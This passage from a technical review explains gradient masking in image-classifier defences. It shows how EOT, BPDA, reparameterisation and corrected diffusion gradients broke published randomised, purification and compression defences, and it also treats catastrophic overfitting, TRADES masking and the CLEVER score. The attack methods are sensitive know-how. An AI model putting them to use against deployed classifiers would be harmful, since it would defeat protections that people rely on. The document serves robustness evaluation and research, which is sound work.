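In 2018 Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly resizing and padding each image. Their defence scales an image 299 pixels square to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel square filled with zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these combinations and left the classifier correct on 32.8 per cent of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations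 as computationally impossible.

An attacker can draw a few new patterns at each step instead of going through all 12,528, because the resulting gradient is correct on average. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns. Using EOT at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, they reduced the accuracy from 32.8 to 0.0 per cent and made the classifier output the chosen wrong class every time. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. An image that fooled it in 90 per cent of runs would pass that test only 35 per cent of the time, so these perturbations must have worked on nearly every pattern.

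Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some neurons in each layer to zero, with probabilities that depend on the size of their outputs, and scales up the others to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a single step along the gradient. This is a poor test of a random model because one step from one draw leaves no chance to correct a bad direction. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at every step. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent at a budget of 0.015 and to 0 per cent at 0.031. Under the stricter ten-out-of-ten rule, accuracy was still below 10 per cent at 0.031.

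The derivation above does not strictly cover this defence, because the defence's probabilities depend on the input and averaging the gradients ignores how the input changes them. The estimate was evidently still good enough for the attack to work.

### How much of the robustness is real

Randomness can make a model actually harder to fool, since a perturbation that works on one draw may fail on the next. An evaluator can separate this gain from masking by increasing the number of draws and steps until the accuracy stops falling. The size of the drop is how much poor gradients or too short a search had inflated the measured accuracy. The randomness can have added at most the difference between the remaining accuracy and that of the undefended classifier under the same budget. With random resizing, the remaining accuracy was no higher than the undefended classifier's.

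The measured robustness of a random defence also depends on how many times the model is run. Suppose a perturbed image fools a model in 20 per cent of runs. A single test will count it as correctly classified 80 per cent of the time. If the attacker can submit it ten times and needs only one success, the model classifies it correctly every time with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11 per cent. If the defender instead runs the model ten times and takes the majority label, that label is correct more than 99 per cent of the time. (Randomised smoothing uses a vote of this kind to compute a certificate.) A robust accuracy for a random defence therefore means little unless the evaluator states which rule applied.

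### Purifiers that run in a loop

A *purifier* is a generative model that rebuilds an image before classification to try to remove any adversarial perturbation. Many purifiers apply a network repeatedly, each time to the previous output. With $N$ steps, the backward pass multiplies $N$ matrices of derivatives. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10 per cent at each step falls to about 0.003 per cent of its original size, while one that grows by 10 per cent at each step becomes almost 14,000 times as large.

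The backward pass also needs the values from every forward step, so the memory required grows in proportion to $N$. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) gives the example of a 2-gigabyte purification model that needs up to 25 gigabytes for only five steps. An attacker can save memory by *checkpointing*, which means storing only the image between steps and recomputing the other values during the backward pass. This takes more time but gives the same gradient if the arithmetic is exact.

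PixelDefend, a 2018 defence by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model that assigns probabilities to images. It purifies each input by looking for the most probable image within a small distance of it, on the theory that adversarial examples are improbable. Song and colleagues reported 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but had ruled out an attack through the whole defence because the gradients would vanish and the attack would need too much computation. Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems with BPDA, which does not differentiate the purification step, and accuracy fell to 9 per cent. They replaced the original generative model with a closely related one for which trained weights were available. When they put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, it added no robustness.

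Defense-GAN uses a generator $G$ that turns a short vector $z$ into an image. To classify $x$, it searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and classifies that image instead. Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the entire search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the image, their attack fooled the strongest version less than 5 per cent of the time. As with the ballot classifiers, this failure suggested that the gradients were broken.

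*Reparameterisation* removes the loop from the gradient. Let $f$ be the classifier and $g$ the purifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and searches over $z$ instead of over the pixels. Then

$$f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),$$

and the gradient no longer has to pass through $g$. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as $h$, because the closest generated image to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$. Athalye and colleagues solved

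$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ becomes small as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. On MNIST this found an adversarial example for every image. The average distortion was 1.46 times what an undefended classifier required, which is a real but modest gain.

Those images would defeat a purifier that always found the closest generated image. The actual Defense-GAN finds it only approximately, and often moved the adversarial images to points that the classifier labelled correctly. Against the actual defence, Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA, which lowered accuracy to 55 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret because it results from errors in the defence's search, and an attacker with a better model of those errors might get around them.

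### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a purifier called DiffPure. It first adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the input,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,$$

and then removes the noise step by step. The time $t^*$ sets $\alpha$ and so the amount of noise. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow no further apart, and generally closer, as noise is added to both. Too much noise also destroys the features that determine the label, so $t^*$ has to be a compromise.

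Nie and colleagues recognised that a serious test of DiffPure needed the gradient of the whole denoising process, and they computed it by the *adjoint method*. This method solves a second equation that retraces the denoising in reverse and recovers the gradient along the way, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure appeared to beat the best adversarially trained models by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. But the adjoint gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's errors are small, as Nie and colleagues acknowledged.

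Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested whether the adjoint method was accurate enough. To compute gradients, they replaced the denoising with a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and differentiated through it directly. Using PGD with 20 draws per gradient and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.38 per cent with adjoint gradients to 46.84 per cent. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that also uses the input to guide the denoising, fell from 75.59 per cent under BPDA to 24.06 per cent. SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, had 57.76 per cent accuracy under the adjoint attack, compared with 53.69 per cent for the classifier alone. Its accuracy fell to 49.28 per cent with direct differentiation, so the defence had made the classifier slightly less robust.

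BPDA had broken PixelDefend, but it left DiffPure with 81.45 per cent robust accuracy. BPDA assumes that the purifier returns its input nearly unchanged, which poorly describes a diffusion model that redraws part of the image from random noise. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60 per cent and was also weaker than PGD with EOT. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on such purifiers to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. *ADBM* (2024) combined PGD with checkpointing and many random draws, and measured 45.83 per cent for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps.

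### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that earlier implementations often did not meet this condition. A widely used solver rounds the time values it receives, so code that ignores this can give the denoising model slightly different time values on the two passes. Some implementations did not reuse the same noise, which matters for purifiers whose guidance depends on it, and others left out the gradient through the guidance. Many attacks also averaged too few random draws because their software processed them one at a time.

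Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and ran AutoAttack on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. With a single purification at the end, as in most earlier tests, DiffPure kept 48.05 per cent accuracy, close to Lee and Kim's figure. They then purified each image ten times and applied two stricter definitions of the result. One counts an image as robust only if all ten labels are correct, and the other takes a majority vote:

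| Purifier and gradients used | All ten correct | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure, full gradients, earlier code | 36.91% | not reported |
| DiffPure, full gradients, corrected | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP, BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP, full gradients, earlier code | 31.05% | not reported |
| GDMP, full gradients, corrected | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The earlier full-gradient figures come from PGD rather than AutoAttack, so the code may explain only part of the difference. Under the majority vote, evaluating with BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by 33 points. The 39.45 per cent figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at this budget. Kassis and colleagues attribute the resistance that remains to the purifier's high randomness.

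Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) wrote the earlier code for *DiffHammer*. They argued that EOT can itself weaken an attack, because only some purifications of an image are vulnerable and averaging over all of them dilutes the useful gradients. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients. Under the majority vote, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure by only three images and did worse on GDMP, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39 per cent against the standard attack's 16.80. This suggests that averaging was not the main problem. When all ten labels had to be correct, however, the selective attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16 per cent against the standard attack's 17.19, a difference of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attributed this to chance, but Wang and colleagues designed their attack for this setting,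 and 256 images are too few to rule out a real advantage.

MimicDiffusion is the clearest case of masking among these purifiers. It generates its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance, so the whole gradient has to flow through the guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported more than 92 per cent accuracy under attack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and purified each image 128 times. They measured 25.78 per cent accuracy on the smaller of two classifiers when the label was decided by majority vote, and 2.73 per cent when all 128 labels had to be correct.

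They also built an attack that spreads each change smoothly over neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise drowns out changes to single pixels more easily. It reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3 per cent. This attack limits the change by a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm, so it belongs to a different threat model and its result does not replace the 39.45 per cent at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0 per cent for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same attack and a substantially better result for its own. That comparison used only 64 images and was run by the defence's designers, who seldom attack their own work as hard as others do.

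### Compression and realistic reconstructions

Diffusion purifiers take a lot of computation to test, but the compression defences in *Keep It Real* take much less. The study attacked these defences on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. For one of them, a learned compression model called Hyperprior, it also ran the attack with random noise in place of the gradient. After 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 77.84 per cent with the real gradient and 76.58 per cent with noise, compared with 79.20 per cent on clean images. The study then trained a small network to imitate the compression and used its gradient in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98 per cent at a budget of 4/255.

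Repeating the compression also masks gradients. A defence that applied JPEG compression 50 times kept 67.92 per cent accuracy against an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10 per cent against an attack that differentiated through one. The lower figure is close to the 5.50 per cent accuracy of a defence that compressed the image once.

Compression models that produce realistic images held up better. Such a model fills in plausible detail, for instance the texture of leaves, where compression has discarded the original. One model, CRDR, has a setting for realism, which allows a comparison within a single defence. At 4/255 the accuracies were:

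| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The high-realism version's accuracy was almost twice as high after ten attack steps as after 400. By 400 steps the figures had nearly levelled off, and the high-realism version kept 31 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for the low-realism one. *Keep It Real* concludes that realism gives real robustness. The loss was about equally jagged at both settings, which supports this conclusion because it makes extra masking an unlikely explanation for the difference.

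Some masking may remain at both settings. When CRDR ran several times in a row, the best attack again used fewer rounds than the defence. *Keep It Real* also suggests there may be masking at 16/255, where attacking with the imitation network left 7.98 per cent accuracy and attacking with the true gradient left 13.93 per cent. But the imitation-network attack ran for 100 steps and the true-gradient attack for ten. In a separate test with 100 steps, the true-gradient attack lowered accuracy to 2.54 per cent.

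The imitation network failed completely on Lee and Kim's own diffusion purifier, where accuracy was 69 per cent on images attacked at 8/255 and 68 per cent on clean ones. PGD with EOT, differentiating through a weaker version of the purifier that used nine denoising steps, left an average of 28.1 per cent correct among 64 images that the system had classified correctly before the attack. The test took two days on two data-centre processors.

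CRDR did not help classifiers that were already robust. *Keep It Real* placed it in front of eleven of the best adversarially robust ImageNet models, and all eleven lost accuracy, both on clean images and at every budget. The study suggests that compression may discard features these models rely on, or that the models may have overfitted to clean images and to the kind of noise PGD produces, but it did not test either explanation.

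## Gradient masking learned during training

An ordinary differentiable network can have masked gradients even without a component that spoils them, such as a rounding step, a saturated softmax or a random crop. The usual cause is adversarial training with an attack that is too weak.

### A second way to reach a low training loss

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under the worst allowed change to each image:

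$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Training approximates the inner maximum with an attack, and with FGSM the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_\theta\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The weights now determine both the loss at the altered image and, through the gradient, which altered image the attack produces. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. Or its loss can curve so sharply near the training images that FGSM picks a harmless change, although other changes within the budget still cause errors. They call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare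 it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

A constructed example with one input shows how small a change to the network can make FGSM fail. Let the margin at a signed distance $t$ from a training input be $1 - 2t$, with a budget of 1. FGSM moves to $t = 1$, where the margin is −1, and succeeds. Now suppose the margin rises at a rate of 1 while $t$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, and still falls at a rate of 2 everywhere else. FGSM moves the wrong way, to $t = -1$, where the margin is 2.97. The attack has increased the margin, even though the minimum distortion has grown only from 0.5 to 0.515. PGD with steps of 0.1 also fails if it starts at the original input, because it keeps moving between 0 and −0.1. From a random start, it succeeds about nine times in ten.

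The network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples of size 16/255, which failed completely under PGD, shows the same pattern. It classified 71 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 88.5 per cent of FGSM examples of that size.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and other co-authors had adversarially trained on ImageNet with budgets of up to 16/256. The training attack, Step-LL, is a version of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest score. Kurakin and his co-authors knew that multi-step attacks broke the network, but these attacks transfer poorly between models, so they expected it to resist black-box attackers. The table gives the error rates that Tramèr and colleagues measured for this network and for an ordinary one at a budget of 16/256:

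| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Judged by Step-LL alone, training appeared to have removed almost all of the damage. But perturbations computed on Inception v4, without access to the trained network, caused more errors than perturbations computed on the network itself. The attack with a random step uses half the perturbation budget to change every pixel at random, then computes the gradient at the new point and uses the other half to follow it. It caused more errors than the attack with two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps worked better,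 as expected.

The gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, so they had not vanished as they do in a saturated network. But their direction had become less useful. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss from Step-LL fell from 19 to 7 per cent of the loss from an iterative attack.

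Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1 per cent on Inception v4, compared with 39.2 per cent for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, in addition to any resistance it gave the network.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the training examples on other networks with fixed weights, so the network in training cannot weaken them. This reduced the highest error rate of a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, under a set of transferred attacks from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent. White-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps remained about as effective as before, so the remedy mainly helps against black-box attackers. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the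 problem either. A network trained this way on MNIST was more than 90 per cent accurate under its own training attack but only 18.0 per cent accurate under PGD with 20 steps.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training costs much less than training with PGD, so researchers kept trying to make it work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, succeeded with a random start and a suitable step size, and gave the usual failure its name. In *catastrophic overfitting*, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training data. Accuracy under FGSM rises quickly at the same time, as *SORA* (2026) notes. Gomes trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and happened to catch one collapse:

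| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no collapse | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

One-step training can be nearly as good as PGD training before it collapses. After the collapse, clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy, the two metrics normally tracked during one-step training, are both higher.

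Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Checks every 50 batches showed that this similarity declined for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which is too short a period to catch reliably by checking once per epoch (one pass through the training data). PGD with only three steps missed the collapse, and robust accuracy measured with it rose to 86 per cent. The images with the smallest margins tended to become vulnerable first.

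Researchers disagree about the cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, attribute it to a loss of *local linearity*, meaning that the gradient starts to change direction within the allowed region. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A random start is not enough with larger perturbation budgets. In one of their comparisons, FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00 per cent robust accuracy and PGD training at 50.48 per cent.

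*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, as in the one-input example above. This is an early sign of the same distortion.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes instead that the network learns to use the perturbation as a trigger, much like the trigger of a backdoor that an attacker plants in training data. This could explain why a network classifies FGSM images better than clean ones. It fits less well with Tramèr and colleagues' finding that the perturbations were also weak against other networks, which had never learned such a trigger. But that study used a different attack and dataset, and both mechanisms may occur.

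### Remedies for the collapse

A random start delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), Jia, Zhang and colleagues found that it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start mainly helps a network recover. In its experiments, training with a random start overfitted after about 15,000 batches, while FGSM training without one kept its robustness when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

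Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, targets local linearity directly. It adds a penalty of

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradients at the two points have the same direction. Computing it takes time, because training must differentiate through the gradients themselves.

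Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods on the same network with the same settings. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM (larger random start) | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 min |
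| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET (removes label information) | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| SSAT | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 min |
| ELLE (encourages local linearity) | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 min |
| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM appears to do fairly well here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that scored highest under ten-step PGD during training, so its 37.3 per cent comes from a network saved before any collapse. They also averaged the weights over time in the one-step methods, so the last row is the fairest comparison with multi-step training. The best one-step methods come close to it in less than half the time. LIET, the strongest of those shown, is Pan and Yao's own design.

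AutoAttack usually finds a few more adversarial examples than PGD even without masking, but the drops of 13 points for SSAT and 15 for ELLE are too large for that to explain. ELLE's results under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what two runs at about 47 per cent and one at about 3 per cent would give. Under PGD the standard deviation was only 8.8 points, so even 50 steps of PGD probably greatly overstated the failed run's robustness.

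Pan found that moving in a straight line from the time-averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5 per cent but removed 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back. Pan's method instead resets them to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas with resets all four stayed robust, averaging 50.45 per cent.

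Pan calculates that the results, from only four runs, are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. The outcome also depends on the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network ended at 7.94 per cent. Resets did not rescue plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan had measured the collapse, because the average eventually drifts there too.

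### Logit pairing

Masking can also arise when training uses several attack steps. In 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed *adversarial logit pairing*, which penalizes differences between a network's logits on a clean image and on its adversarial version, to make the network respond to both in the same way. But the penalty also falls if the attack fails to find changes that move the logits far.

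Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-evaluated the defence in the same year, and Mosbach and co-authors showed that logit pairing methods can fool gradient-based attacks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) write in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that the approach was abandoned because of such findings. Pairing does not always cause masking, though. Pan's method also penalises the squared difference between clean and adversarial logits, and the runs that did not collapse remained robust under AutoAttack.

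### Masking in TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2019, is still a common baseline for adversarial training. It resembles logit pairing but compares output probabilities:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on clean images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to this difference.

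Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave very different networks:

| Attack | Regular run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The network with the higher PGD accuracy had about half the other's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so choosing by PGD accuracy would have selected the less robust network. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack and uses random search instead of gradients, fooled the network from the masked run on many more inputs than PGD did.

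They counted a run as masked if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points, and repeated the training ten times for each setting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs was:

| $\beta$ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A smaller weight on robustness and smaller batches thus made masking more common, as did a higher learning rate. With $\beta = 3$ and batches of 128, none of the ten runs was masked at a learning rate of 0.01, but all ten were at 0.05. Masking was also more common on datasets with more classes. With $\beta = 1$ and batches of 256, it occurred in one of six runs on CIFAR-10 and in all ten on CIFAR-100.

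To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC), a measure from 2019 of how much further an attack could still raise the loss. Let $x^k$ be the image after $k$ steps and $g$ the gradient of the loss there. Then

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x + \delta - x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x,\, g\rangle.$$

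With a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of 2 at one pixel, that pixel adds 0 to the total if the attack has already raised it by 0.03, 0.06 if the attack has left it unchanged, and 0.12 if the attack has lowered it by 0.03. A large FOSC means that the attack stopped where the gradient still indicated a substantial change, as happens when the gradient keeps changing direction. In the masked run, FOSC rose sharply while PGD accuracy barely changed.

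A gradient of exactly zero also gives a FOSC of zero, so the measure would miss the masking in the ballot classifiers. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, uses FOSC in a screening step for robustness tests and reports that 92 per cent of the configurations flagged by the screening did have masking. That figure does not show how many masked models the screening missed.

Li and colleagues trace the masking to the training attack, which pushes the network's output away from its output on the clean input instead of away from the correct label. When they replaced this attack with ordinary PGD, masking almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4 to 50.3 per cent. They also noticed that some masked runs recovered by themselves after a large change to the weights.

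Their remedy triggers such a change by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch if FOSC exceeds a threshold. For the same set of seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9 to 20.0 per cent and lowered accuracy under PGD from 27.6 to 24.5 per cent, which matches the regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, which is intended to flatten the loss, did not help. At $\beta = 3$, all ten runs with it were masked, compared with seven of ten without it.

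### Why multi-step training holds up better

Networks trained with standard PGD adversarial training lost little of their measured robustness under stronger attacks. Gomes's PGD-trained network and the one that Pan and Yao trained without weight averaging each lost only 2 points when tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD. Two published defences that Gomes tested in the same way, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, lost 28.5 and 34.5 points.

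This is probably because distorting the loss close to the training image is enough to defeat FGSM but does not stop an attack that starts elsewhere or soon leaves the distorted area. To weaken PGD as much, the network would need misleading gradients along most of the paths the attack might take. TRADES shows that this can happen even with ten steps, so the number of steps alone does not rule out masking.

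## How the CLEVER score is computed

Masked gradients mislead attacks, and CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is designed to measure robustness without depending on any attack. Computing the score requires no search for adversarial examples, but it still requires gradients at random points around the input. A theorem relates the steepest gradient near the input to a lower bound on the minimum distortion, and a statistical method estimates how steep that gradient is.

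### From the steepest slope to a safe distance

If a margin is 6 and can fall by at most 3 per unit of distance, it stays positive for a distance of 2. The theorem applies this reasoning to a classifier. Let $g(x) = Z_c(x) - Z_j(x)$ be the margin of the predicted class $c$ over a rival $j$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the margin changes by the accumulated slope:

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt.$$

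The most that a perturbation of a given size can change the margin depends on the norm that measures it. If the threat model uses the norm $\|\delta\|_p$, the relevant size of the gradient is the *dual norm*:

$$\|v\|_q = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le 1} v\cdot\delta, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, while the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a linear margin has gradient $(3, -4)$ at two pixels. A change of Euclidean length 0.1 can shift the margin by at most $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the maximum shift is $0.1 \times (3+4) = 0.7$, which FGSM's sign rule achieves.

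Now let $L$ be the largest value of $\|\nabla g\|_q$ in the ball of radius $R$ around $x$. This is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. The integral cannot be lower than $-L\|\delta\|_p$, so for every perturbation within the ball

$$g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - L\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p < g(x)/L$. No perturbation smaller than

$$\min\!\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right)$$

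can therefore make class $j$ overtake class $c$. The cap at $R$ is necessary because the margin may fall faster outside the ball, a point also made in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library that includes CLEVER. To cover every wrong class, one computes the bound for each rival and takes the smallest.

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved this result for classifiers with continuous gradients. The bound is exact for a linear classifier, because its slope is the same everywhere. They used a local constant because a robust classifier should be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes. A global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions.

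Most image classifiers use ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 where their input crosses zero, so the classifiers' gradients are not continuous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* extends the theorem to these classifiers by replacing the gradient norm with the steepest slope in any direction. Along a straight line in input space, the slope of a ReLU network jumps at only finitely many points. Between these points the margin cannot change faster than $L$, so adding up the changes over all the pieces gives the same inequality as before.

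Software can return a wrong gradient at a ReLU's kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ everywhere, but software computes its slope at zero as 2. They prove that almost all ReLU networks are free of this problem, and a randomly chosen point has practically no chance of landing on a kink anyway.

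### Estimating the constant from samples

The margin $g(x)$ takes one run of the network to compute, but $L$ is a maximum over infinitely many points. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a formula that bounds $L$ for networks with one hidden layer. For deeper ReLU networks, Jordan and Dimakis showed that no algorithm that always runs in polynomial time can guarantee even a rough approximation of $L$, at least in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and under a standard assumption of complexity theory. CLEVER estimates $L$ by sampling, without a guarantee.

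The algorithm draws 1,024 points uniformly from the ball around the input, computes $\|\nabla g\|_q$ at each by backpropagation, and keeps only the largest value. It does this for 500 batches, which gives 500 batch maxima from 512,000 gradients. The largest of these maxima cannot exceed $L$ and usually falls below it, so the algorithm estimates $L$ by extrapolating from the batch maxima using *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in random samples behave.

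The central theorem of that field concerns the maximum of a large number of independent draws. If its distribution settles into a stable shape after suitable rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

$$G(y) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right] \text{ for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \text{ for } y \ge a.$$

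CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite maximum, as do the gradient norms in the ball. Maximum likelihood finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the 500 batch maxima most probable. The end point $a$ then replaces $L$, and the score is $\min(g(x)/a, R)$. The original experiments always used $R = 5$.

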